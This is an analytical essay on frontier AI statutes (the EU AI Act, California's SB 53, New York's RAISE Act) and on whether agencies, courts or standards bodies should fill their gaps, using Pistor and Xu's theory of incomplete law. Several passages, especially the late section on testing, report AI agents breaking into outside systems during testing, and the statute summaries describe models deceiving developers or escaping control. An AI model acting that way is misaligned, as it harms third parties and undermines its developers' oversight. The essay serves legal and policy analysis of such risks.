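# Who should fill the gaps in AI statutes: agencies, courts or standards bodies

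## The laws on frontier AI and the bodies that can add to them

A statute is a law that a legislature passes, such as an act of Congress or of a state legislature in the United States. In the European Union it is often a "regulation", which the European Parliament and the Council of member governments adopt together. Since 2024 the EU and several American states have passed statutes on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Legislators mostly define these models by the amount of computing used to train them, the revenue of the company behind them, or both. They wrote the laws before anyone knew what the models would be able to do, so some institution has to decide cases that the texts do not settle.

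A gap in a statute is a case that the statute fails to cover, or covers so vaguely that someone must decide what it means. Law teachers like to illustrate this with a town council that bans "vehicles" from its park, with cars and motorbikes in mind. Thirty years later, people start riding electric scooters through the park, and it is unclear whether the ban covers them because the councillors never considered scooters. The council could reword the ban, the parks department could issue a rule on scooters, or a judge could decide the point when a rider contests a fine. A longer statute would leave fewer gaps, but no drafter can list what nobody has yet imagined, which is why legal theorists call such law incomplete.

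California's frontier AI statute was less than a year old when AI models began breaking into outside computer systems. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the law did not cover the case involving OpenAI.

### Three statutes

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Much of it concerns AI systems with a particular use, such as screening job applicants, but one part covers general-purpose AI models, the large models that chatbots and AI agents run on. Any company that offers such a model in the EU must comply, wherever its headquarters are (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, 2026). Every provider must document certain information for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content used in training. Providers of the most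 advanced models, those that may pose "systemic risks", must also address risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) includes among these risks cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, models that escape human control, damage to fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material. The compliance site Tech Jacks Solutions gives the threshold for this group as 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training.

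These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to investigate, order corrections and impose fines only on 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It acts through its AI Office, which can now demand documents and get access to a model to test it. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

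In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk AI systems, which companies would otherwise have had to meet from 2 August 2026. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used to screen job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The legislators' stated reason was that neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the change came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. The change did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* had noted during the negotiations that the delay would not directly affect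 the AI Office's powers over those models, and the Office began enforcing those duties on 2 August 2026.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, was the first American state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. California bills ordinarily take effect the following January, according to Moses (2026) in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, so companies have had to comply since the start of 2026. The act defines two tiers of developer, according to the copy of the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, which is ten times the EU threshold. A "large frontier developer"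 is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer in California's sense must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, with such basics as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It must also report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

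- theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or tampering with them, where someone dies or suffers injury as a result
- loss of control of a model, again with death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true
- a model's deceiving its developer, outside a test, to get round the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

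Large developers must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document on how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Normally every three months, they must send the Office summaries of their assessments of the risks from their own internal use of models. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks and report concerns. The law mostly lets companies choose their safety measures and requires them to disclose what they chose.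 *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) is named after this approach.

Only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a model above the compute threshold and fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under this clause.

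SB 53 may soon change. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (18 November 2026) presents proposals for state-set safety standards, compulsory outside testing, and authority to order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model. It also includes a proposed power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. None of these proposals is law yet. Some of them resemble parts of SB 1047, the broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, which would have required shutdown capabilities and annual outside audits.

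New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a tougher law but is now much like California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment replaced the original text and dropped a ban on deploying models that pose an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", which the Future of Privacy Forum had listed among the main differences from SB 53. It also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, so a first violation can cost a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and a repeat violation $3 million instead of $30 million.

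The amended RAISE Act uses the compute and revenue thresholds and the definition of catastrophic risk from California's SB 53, and requires the same frameworks and transparency reports. It applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, and exempts academic research by the state's accredited universities. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the act does not cover a company that only uses someone else's model or builds products on it. The act differs from SB 53 mostly in how it is administered. Under the text from the New York State Senate, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so. The reports go to a new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which can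 also write rules to implement the act. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with this office, renew it every two years, and pay a share of the office's costs. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. Unlike SB 53, the RAISE Act has no protections for whistleblowers.

Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). How long these state laws last depends partly on the federal government. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's lawyers, who consider the New York and California laws prime targets. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

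### Who can fill a gap

The legislature can amend its own statute. An amendment binds everyone the statute covers, as well as the agencies and courts that apply it. The EU set new dates for high-risk systems this way, and New York used an amendment to rewrite the RAISE Act.

An agency is a public body, inside the executive branch or independent of it, that a statute puts in charge of a subject. If the statute also lets the agency make rules, they bind every company in the class they describe, as long as the agency stays within its power. New York's new office is an example. In the EU, the Commission often makes such rules through a "delegated act", a binding measure that supplements or amends non-essential parts of a law.

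Courts decide only disputes that others bring to them, so whether a court hears a question depends on who may sue. Under both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the state's attorney general brings the civil suits for penalties. A judgment binds the parties, and in the American system a higher court's reading of a statute also binds the courts below it in later cases. The Court of Justice of the European Union is the final authority on EU law.

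A technical standards body is an organisation, usually private, whose committees of engineers, company staff and other specialists agree on written specifications called standards. A standard has legal force only when a contract or a law refers to it. Under EU law, a company that follows a "harmonised standard", which a European standards body writes at the Commission's request, is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The AI Act also provides for voluntary codes of practice, which model providers can follow to show that they meet their duties, but according to the 2026 amending regulation, these codes carry no such presumption.

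A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a private, industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members under the supervision of a public regulator. One example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. FINRA's rules bind its members and the people who work for them, so an SRO's reach depends on whether firms can do business without joining. None of the three AI statutes creates an SRO.

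### Four yardsticks

Speed is the time that passes between the moment a gap comes to light and the moment a binding answer applies to it.

Expertise is the technical knowledge of frontier models that a body's staff have or can get from others, including facts that only the developers know.

Accountability is the extent to which the people affected by a decision can find out who made it and why, and get it changed.

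Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, through its own actions, consistently or repeatedly steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Resistance to capture is a body's ability to withstand this. A single rule that suits a company does not prove capture, since the regulator may have agreed with the company on the merits.

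## Incomplete law and residual lawmaking power

*Incomplete Law* (Pistor and Xu, 2003) argues that even countries with well-run courts set up regulators for their financial markets because law is incomplete. A complete law would settle every relevant case in advance, so clearly that everyone bound by it would agree on what it means and an enforcer with the evidence could apply it to the letter, without interpretation. In Pistor and Xu's view, every law anyone could actually write is incomplete.

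Laws are incomplete because people want them to treat everyone alike and to last. A legislature that writes one text for millions of people and several decades cannot foresee every case. It could get closer to completeness by writing a separate law for each case, as American legislatures once did when they chartered companies one at a time by special act. Such an act can fit its one company closely, but it gives no guidance to anyone else, every change requires another act, and interest groups can influence it more easily. Amid allegations of corruption, many states adopted general incorporation laws from the 1830s on, and in 1897 Delaware amended its constitution to ban special charters altogether. Technological change makes general laws more incomplete because it keeps producing cases that their drafters did not foresee. Legislators also sometimes leave gaps in a law on purpose, trusting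 the courts to fill them.

The idea comes from economics, where Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore had modelled contracts that leave some future events unaddressed. *Elasticity, Incompleteness, and Constitutive Rules* quotes Hart and Moore's explanation that it may be too expensive to spell out, in enforceable terms, what each party must do in every conceivable situation. In this theory, the owner of the asset decides what happens in the situations the contract leaves out. If a factory leases a machine and the lease does not mention modifications, the machine's owner decides whether the factory may modify it. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole disputed how much this limits contracts, arguing in 1999 that two parties who cannot describe future events may still foresee what they stand to gain or lose, and can build a contract on that. A legislature can hardly do the same, since it cannot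 negotiate with everyone a law will bind.

A statute has no owner to decide what it leaves open, so Pistor and Xu ask who should have that power. They call it residual lawmaking power, and it covers interpreting existing law, adapting it to changed circumstances and extending it to new cases. It can stay with the legislature or go to courts or regulators. It is narrower than the power to create new legal principles, which judges in common-law countries such as England also have. In civil-law countries such as Germany, the official doctrine is that judges only interpret the law, but Pistor and Xu argue that interpretation involves some lawmaking whenever the text does not decide the case.

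Laws can be incomplete in two ways. A law with Type I incompleteness names a broad outcome or duty and leaves open which actions fall under it. Tort law, for example, makes people pay for damage they cause to others' lives or property, without listing the ways of causing it. A law with Type II incompleteness lists specific actions and so misses others that do similar harm. Criminal codes tend to be Type II, with separate offences for theft, embezzlement and damage to property. SB 53's list of four critical safety incidents is also Type II, while the ban on "unreasonable risk of critical harm" that New York dropped from the RAISE Act was Type I.

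### Stealing electricity

Theft was a fairly complete offence until people could steal electricity. German law defined theft as taking a thing that belonged to someone else. When some people connected their homes to the power lines without paying, the Reichsgericht, then Germany's supreme court, had to decide whether electricity was a "thing". It held that it was not, and acquitted them. The judges reasoned that extending the offence by analogy would breach *nulla poena sine lege*, the principle that the state may punish only what the law already forbids. In April 1900 the legislature created a separate offence of taking electrical energy. This closed the gap for future cases, but the new offence was another Type II provision and covered only electrical energy.

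American courts reached a different result with a similar offence. They asked whether someone could appropriate the thing taken, and gave little weight to whether it was a physical object. In 1937 the Supreme Court of Illinois said the test was whether something is "capable of appropriation by another than the owner". On that reading, the old law of theft already covered electricity without new legislation. The point still took time to settle, and a New York court was dealing with it as late as 1978. By then New York had made "theft of services" an offence, which covered anything from riding a train without a ticket to tapping a power line. Pistor and Xu see this as a legislature moving from Type II to Type I to cover actions it could not list.

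Pistor and Xu credit English judges with the American approach, but they leave out the Electric Lighting Act of 1882, in which Parliament had made the fraudulent taking of electricity punishable as larceny. England is therefore better evidence that a legislature can sometimes anticipate a gap. Pistor and Xu also report that in 1993 an English appeal court refused to reason by analogy from the electricity cases when people had used telephone lines without paying.

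The German and American courts faced the same conduct and a similar text, but they ruled differently because the judges disagreed about how much residual lawmaking power they had. The German ruling protected defendants from a law they could not have read in advance, but it let people take electricity without being guilty of theft until parliament acted. The American ruling closed the gap at once, but the first defendants learned only in court that the offence covered them.

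### Four ideas close to incompleteness

A law can be incomplete even when none of its words are vague. SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is exact, but it excludes a dangerous model trained with half that much computing.

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the term "open texture" for the way general words, such as "vehicles" in a rule banning vehicles from a park, have a clear core and a doubtful fringe. He explained it in much the same way as Pistor and Xu explain incompleteness. If the world had a limited number of features and we knew them all, we could provide for every case beforehand, but "plainly this world is not our world". Hart also described legislatures that set a very general standard and leave an administrative body to work out the detail. Pistor and Xu concede that they add little to this description. They contribute a comparison of institutions, asking which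 body should decide doubtful cases, whereas Hart was explaining what law is and what judges do in such cases.

A person may also go unpunished because nobody can prove what they did. *Fiduciary Duty in Transitional Civil Law Jurisdictions* (Pistor and Xu, 2002) distinguishes this from incomplete law, under which someone may escape punishment even when the evidence is beyond dispute. The acquittal of the German electricity users, for example, depended on the meaning of one word.

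The idea closest to incomplete law is the choice between rules and standards, which the Harvard scholar Louis Kaplow analysed in economic terms. A rule fixes the content of the law before people act ("do not exceed 90 kilometres an hour"), while a standard leaves much of it to the enforcer afterwards ("drive at a reasonable speed"). Rules cost more to write and standards cost more to apply, so rules are more economical when the same situation recurs often. Rules also vary in precision. FindLaw's entry on legal rules gives the example of an environmental regulation, which becomes more precise as it distinguishes more types of pollutant. Type I laws resemble standards and Type II laws resemble rules, and Pistor and Xu say they build on this literature. But while Kaplow asks how much detail is worth its cost, Pistor and Xu argue that no amount of detail can make a law complete. Even a statute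 made entirely of rules therefore needs someone with the power to deal with what it missed.

### How gaps weaken deterrence

The standard economic theory of law enforcement, which goes back to Gary Becker's work in 1968, treats a penalty as a price. The best fine, in the textbook version at FindLaw, is the harm divided by the probability of detection. If an act does $1,000 of harm and the authorities catch one offender in four, the fine should be $4,000, so that on average an offender pays for the harm. This assumes that everyone knows which acts the law covers. Once that is in doubt, the calculation has an extra factor, and the threat of a penalty works only if

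chance that the law is held to apply × chance of proof × sanction > gain from the act.

The following figures are invented for illustration. A company would gain $2 million by skipping a safety measure, and the sanction is $10 million unless the table gives another amount.

| Chance that the law applies | Chance of proof | Sanction | Expected penalty | Effect on the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
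| 100% | 50% | $10 million | $5 million | deterred |
| 40% | 50% | $10 million | $2 million | indifferent |
| 20% | 50% | $10 million | $1 million | goes ahead |
| 20% | 100% | $10 million | $2 million | indifferent |
| 20% | 50% | $30 million | $3 million | deterred |

If the chance of proving the conduct is 50 percent, deterrence fails once the chance that the law applies drops below 40 percent. Better detection does not solve this, because when the chance that the law applies is 20 percent, even certain proof only makes the expected penalty equal to the gain.

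The legislature could triple the sanction, which would deter this company. But the law can be just as unclear about harmless conduct. A second company might have a useful product that is worth $1.5 million to it, and face the same 20 percent risk that a court will read the law as covering the product. At a sanction of $10 million, its expected penalty is $1 million and it goes ahead. At $30 million, the expected penalty is $3 million and it drops the product. Pistor and Xu (2004), in *Beyond Law Enforcement*, argue that lawmakers hold sanctions down to avoid punishing harmless or useful acts, and that the law then deters too little. They also argue that the problem gets worse as a market grows, because there is more to gain from cheating. If the gain in the example rose to $6 million, the $10 million sanction would not deter the company even where the law plainly applied. SB 53's maximum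 of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any company large enough to face it.

Two qualifications apply. First, a penalised firm loses more than the fine. *Predictable Punishments* (2020) points to evidence that most of the damage comes from lost reputation with customers and business partners, although customers presumably mind more when the firm cheated them than when it harmed strangers. Second, uncertainty can also deter people. Pistor and Xu note that under a broad Type I law, some will gamble that the law does not reach them, while others will hold back because it might.

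Courts cannot do much about the shortfall, because they are reactive enforcers. A judge waits for someone to bring a case, because one who went looking for cases would no longer be neutral between the parties. Cases mostly come after the harm, although a court can sometimes order a halt beforehand if asked in time. Regulators are proactive. They can control who enters a market, monitor firms, investigate, and stop an action on their own initiative before it causes harm. Pistor and Xu compare them to the police, who can pull over a car that is being driven strangely and test the driver for alcohol, though only a court can convict. A regulator can raise the first factor in the formula by issuing a rule that settles whether the law applies, and the second by monitoring.

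Pistor and Xu argue that regulators are distinctive because they both write and enforce rules, and learn from enforcement what the rules should be. They do not rest the case for regulators on speed and expertise, because a special parliamentary committee could have both. Regulators need not belong to the state, and Pistor and Xu include stock exchanges that police their own listings.

Pistor and Xu (2002) formalize the argument in *Law Enforcement under Incomplete Law*, using an economic model to compare a regime that relies on courts with one that has a regulator. They define deterrence failure as the loss of social welfare when a regime cannot deter harmful actions. A regulator may prevent more harm, but it is expensive and will sometimes stop beneficial activities. The better regime is the one with the smaller total loss, which is not always the one with a regulator. *Enforcement Failure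 under Incomplete Law*, a related paper, adds that regulators can fail too.

Regulators can fail because they lack good information, as Russia's experience suggests. Pistor and Xu describe how Russia built a securities regulator much like the American one, which brought 1,318 enforcement proceedings in the first year of a new investor protection law and more than 6,000 in 2001. Yet few companies used the market to raise money, and share prices moved together, a sign that investors knew little about individual firms. Company accounts still reflected socialist bookkeeping, so the regulator had little reliable information to work with. China's regulator published only 205 formal rulings between 1997 and 2001, yet China had more than four times as many listed companies, which provincial governments and ministries had picked using inside knowledge. A comparison of two countries cannot establish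 that information explains the difference, and Pistor and Xu do not claim to have ruled out other explanations.

### Who should hold the power

Pistor and Xu would leave residual lawmaking power with the legislature where lawmakers can standardise the harmful actions, meaning describe in advance the types of action that typically cause the harm, and where making new law after the event would be unfair. Criminal law is the clearest example. Courts should have the power where nobody can standardise the actions, making law after the event is acceptable, and change is slow enough for case law to keep up. Regulators should have it where change makes new legislation too burdensome and court rulings too late, and where there is a prospect of large spillover harm, meaning harm to people outside the relationship in which it arises.

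Their standard example of an area suited to courts is company directors' duty of loyalty to shareholders. Directors can breach it in endless ways, a regulator would have to sit in on every board to catch them, and the victims are mostly the shareholders of one company, who can sue. Their examples for regulators are drugs, nuclear power stations and aviation, where an accident may be unlikely but can kill many people, and damages paid afterwards do not undo the harm.

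Of these conditions, the pace of change is the easiest to judge for frontier AI. The hacking case that SB 53 did not cover came in the law's first year. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* attributes the difficulty of keeping up to emergent properties, abilities of AI systems that nobody predicted, and calls for modular rules that a regulator can revise. The EU AI Act already makes some room for revision. According to *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026), its "regulatory sandboxes", supervised settings in which companies try out AI systems, are among the provisions meant to let regulators learn from experiments and adapt the rules. Legislators must also decide when to act. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, the law professor Skladany writes that they may discourage discovery if they act too early, but that the harm may already be under way if they act too late.

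*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) calls the view that fast technology needs fast law intuitive and often wrong, and warns that prescriptive legislation itself threatens the future. This is a good argument against long lists of prohibited techniques, which would date quickly, but a weaker one against giving anyone residual power. Someone must still decide how old and general law, such as the law of negligence, applies to a model that breaks into a company's network, and if no regulator does so, a court will.

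The risk of spillover harm is also fairly clear, since the victims of a catastrophe of the kind that the California and New York laws describe may never have used the model or dealt with its developer. *Governing Hyperobjects* argues that the standard economic model was built to correct spillovers that analysts have already identified, and that it has profound limits when applied to AI. If that is right, it weakens the case for precise remedies such as a tax on harm, but it is not a reason to wait until someone sues.

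Pistor and Xu worry about the expense of watching every company closely when there are thousands of them. Only a handful of developers train frontier models, so a regulator can afford to supervise each one closely, and New York already charges large developers for part of its office's costs. Mistakes are a bigger problem, because a regulator who wrongly holds up a widely useful model deprives a great many people of its benefits, and they may never learn what they missed.

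Frontier AI does badly on the remaining condition, standardisation. Regulators can describe good security for model weights, but nobody can yet reliably list the training decisions that lead a model to escape its developer's control. Pistor and Xu expect under-enforcement to be greatest in this situation, where the expected harm is large and no one can specify in advance the actions that cause it. They suggest giving a regulator discretion to bring an area under its control once there is enough evidence to justify it. They cite the US Securities Act of 1933, which let the Securities and Exchange Commission make, amend and rescind whatever rules it needed to carry out the act. They admit that putting rule-writing and enforcement in the same hands is uncomfortable, and they leave each legal system to find suitable checks.

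Their position on this case is not entirely consistent. In the abstract of the 2002 working-paper version, they prefer regulators only where actions can be standardised and leave all other cases, including this one, to the courts. Yet they justify regulators for drugs, nuclear power and aviation by saying that the harmful actions in those fields are hard to specify beforehand. A drug can go wrong in basic research, in the trials or in the factory, and the source of the problem may become clear only as signs accumulate. I think the two positions can be reconciled because a regulator can standardise information before it can standardise conduct.

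Drug agencies specify which trials a company must run and what it must report before anyone knows what is wrong with a particular drug. The AI statutes already work mostly this way, by requiring frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports.

Such a regime depends on the quality of the reports, which was the problem in Russia. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* found that the duty to report depends on what counts as a "serious incident", which the act defines for AI systems but not for general-purpose models. Developers may also lack the facts themselves, since one of the incidents on California's list is a model deceiving the company that made it.

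The advice to wait for evidence is harder to apply to frontier AI. Securities fraud came in waves, and lawmakers learned from each scandal and still had a market to regulate. The evidence that finally justifies an AI rule could be the catastrophe that the rule should have prevented. Discretion helps only if the regulator may act on warning signs, such as near misses and test results. A legislature has to grant that power before the signs appear.

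### Objections to the theory

Pistor and Xu assume that legislatures, courts and regulators all try to maximise social welfare. They treat corruption and capture as secondary, arguing that abolishing a captured regulator would not cure the under-enforcement that led to its creation. This is a fair defence of having some proactive enforcer, but a poor basis for choosing between particular bodies, because an industry may find one much easier to influence than another, which could reverse their ranking. In their later work on Russia and China, Pistor and Xu warn that highly incomplete law and poor information give enforcers wide discretion, which they can easily misuse.

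*Efficient Regulation*, by the economist Andrei Shleifer (2010), offers a rival explanation for why regulators exist. It argues that regulation is so common because courts fail to settle disputes cheaply, predictably and impartially. If so, the remedy for a gap in an AI statute might be a better court, perhaps one with specialist judges. Pistor and Xu chose England as their main historical case partly to meet this kind of argument, since its courts had a good reputation and regulators emerged there anyway. Both explanations can be true, because even an excellent court has to wait for someone to bring a claim, and a complete law would be of little use if the courts were corrupt.

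Pistor's later work raises another difficulty. In 2013 she described law as "elastic", meaning that governments relax or suspend clear legal commitments in a crisis, as they did when they rescued banks in 2008. *Elasticity, Incompleteness, and Constitutive Rules* argues that the idea of incompleteness misses this because it is about filling in rules within a fixed framework. The EU's postponement of the AI Act's high-risk duties is a milder example. The Act set a clear date, and a theory of gaps does not explain who should have the power to change it.

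Pistor and Xu present their theory as an account of how legal institutions develop, and disclaim any normative recommendations, at least at that stage of their work. They offer no measure of how incomplete a law is and no figure for how much expected harm justifies a regulator. Two people who accept all their conditions could still disagree about whether an agency or a court should fill a particular gap in SB 53 if they make different guesses about how fast AI models will change and how much damage they could do.

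## Kinds of gap in AI statutes, and whom each statute names to fill them

The statutes on frontier AI have at least five kinds of gap. Three are Type II, where the text is too specific, and two are Type I, where it is too open.

### Five clauses and what they miss

**A threshold that technology outgrows (Type II).** The EU and California laws use compute thresholds as a proxy for danger, which becomes less accurate as engineers learn to get more out of each operation. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. After about two years and one month, a developer could use 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, to train a model as capable and dangerous as one that had taken 10²⁶. A model can also become riskier without more training. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* mentions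 models that fall below the EU threshold but pose systemic risks because they reach many users or because of "scaffolding", the software that lets a model use tools and act.

California defines a frontier model by its training compute, so a model below 10²⁶ operations does not qualify, whatever it can do. Under the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, the EU's test is whether a model has "high impact capabilities", and training above 10²⁵ operations only creates a presumption that it does. The Commission can add a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and a provider above the threshold can argue that its model should be excluded. Combining a Type II number with a Type I test lets the EU cover dangerous models that the number alone would miss, but a company just below the threshold cannot be sure that it is exempt from the duties.

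**A closed list of incidents (Type II).** California's SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident. The July 2025 draft, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarises in *SB 53* (2025), defined two of them more broadly. Loss of control of a model counted if it caused death, injury or damage to "rights in money or property", and theft of a model's weights counted even if nobody was harmed. By September, both required death or bodily injury. A later analysis by the same committee lists this among the changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns".

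The difference matters when an AI agent breaks into another company's computers. Under the July wording, a developer might have had to report such a break-in if it caused financial loss, although someone would still have had to decide whether it amounted to "loss of control". Under the final wording, a break-in that injures nobody is reportable only if another entry covers it, for instance because the damage exceeds $1 billion. An earlier draft partly closed this gap, so a lack of foresight cannot fully explain it.

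**A duty that leaves the standard open (Type I).** Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", but it does not say how much risk may remain afterwards. SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they set danger thresholds, apply safeguards and use outside evaluators. As the Assembly committee observed, the bill does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures. The developer is usually the first to fill this kind of gap, when it decides what to write in its framework. A regulator or court may fill it later, if at all.

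**An exemption that covers dangerous conduct (Type I).** Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" until the company markets the model or system or puts it into service. The legislators wanted to protect research, but the words are broad enough to cover a test that goes badly wrong. A vague exemption, like a vague duty, leaves it unclear how far the law reaches. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, notes that development runs from early experiments through the main training run to later fine-tuning and safety training, and that it is unclear whether the exemption covers all of these activities or only some.

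**A stage the drafters left out (Type II).** The AI Act applies to a general-purpose model from its "placing on the market", meaning the first time a company supplies the model in the EU as part of its business. A company that only uses its model internally does not obviously do this. Yet companies often use a model long before they sell it. According to Pistillo, OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and the evaluation group METR found in early 2026 that internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones.

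Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, closes part of this gap. It treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service, unless the model is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect anyone's rights. The Commission reads the recital as denying this exception to models with systemic risk, so most frontier models would not qualify for it. But recitals guide interpretation and are not binding on their own, and Pistillo calls the Act's application to internal use an open question.

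SB 53 deals with internal use more directly, though not completely, through the frameworks and risk summaries it requires of large developers. A company must publish a transparency report only when it "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party. The July draft would also have made companies publish their assessments of internal use, but the final act keeps the risk summaries confidential.

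### Does the AI Act cover testing?

During testing in the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Because of these incidents, the exemption in Article 2(8), previously a drafting problem, is now actively disputed.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Constantin (2026), citing a Euronews report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents on the incidents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for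 technological sovereignty, said in Dublin on 14 October that the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used, but she did not name the companies.

A Commission spokesperson has since confirmed that both companies replied and that the Commission is assessing the replies. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

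Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the dispute as the first test of the Act's enforcement. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that report in *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), both incidents happened before the companies had placed the models on the EU market. On a plain reading, Article 2(8) settles the matter because it exempts testing before release.

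Other parts of the Act support this reading. *Recital 25* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) extends the exclusion to "product-oriented" testing, so it makes no difference that the companies were developing commercial products. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they are marketed. "Putting into service" does not fit well either, since the Act defines it as supplying a system for first use, or for the provider's own use in the EU, "for its intended purpose", and breaking into another company is not the intended purpose of a test. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, pointed to this gap when he told Euronews that the Act "never envisaged" agents escaping while a company was still testing them.

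The Commission can find support for the opposite reading in the same Act. Article 55(1)(b) requires providers of models with systemic risk to address risks that may come from the "development", as well as the sale and use, of those models. If Article 2(8) removed everything that happens before release, the word "development" would have almost no effect. Two other duties begin before release. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold or learning that a model will reach it, either of which can happen before training ends. It must also document how it trained and tested the model.

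On its question-and-answer page, the Commission accepted Article 2(8) "as a general matter" but concluded from these clauses that certain duties apply during the development of models intended for the market. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the Commission's later guidelines start a model's lifecycle at the beginning of the large pre-training run, the main and most expensive stage of training. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* from artificialintelligenceact.eu takes this to mean that the duties apply from that point.

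On this argument, the Act holds a company that intends to sell a model accountable for how it assessed and reduced risks during development, but does not regulate the test itself. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans described the incidents similarly, as a possible failure of risk assessment during internal research. The argument would not cover an experimental model that the company never intended to release, however dangerous the experiment.

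A Commission official, however, told Euronews anonymously that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Euronews reported that the incident also affected customers in the EU, and that the Commission compares it to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison is a good argument for such a rule, but the rule is hard to find in the Act. Nothing in Article 2(8) ends the exemption when a model escapes.

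The closest provision is a sentence in the same paragraph that excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, according to the text reprinted by DATUREX, a German data protection firm. The sentence seems to be about trials that a company plans to hold outside the laboratory, although the agents did end up in real computer systems. Scannell told Euronews that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent was put into service because it escaped.

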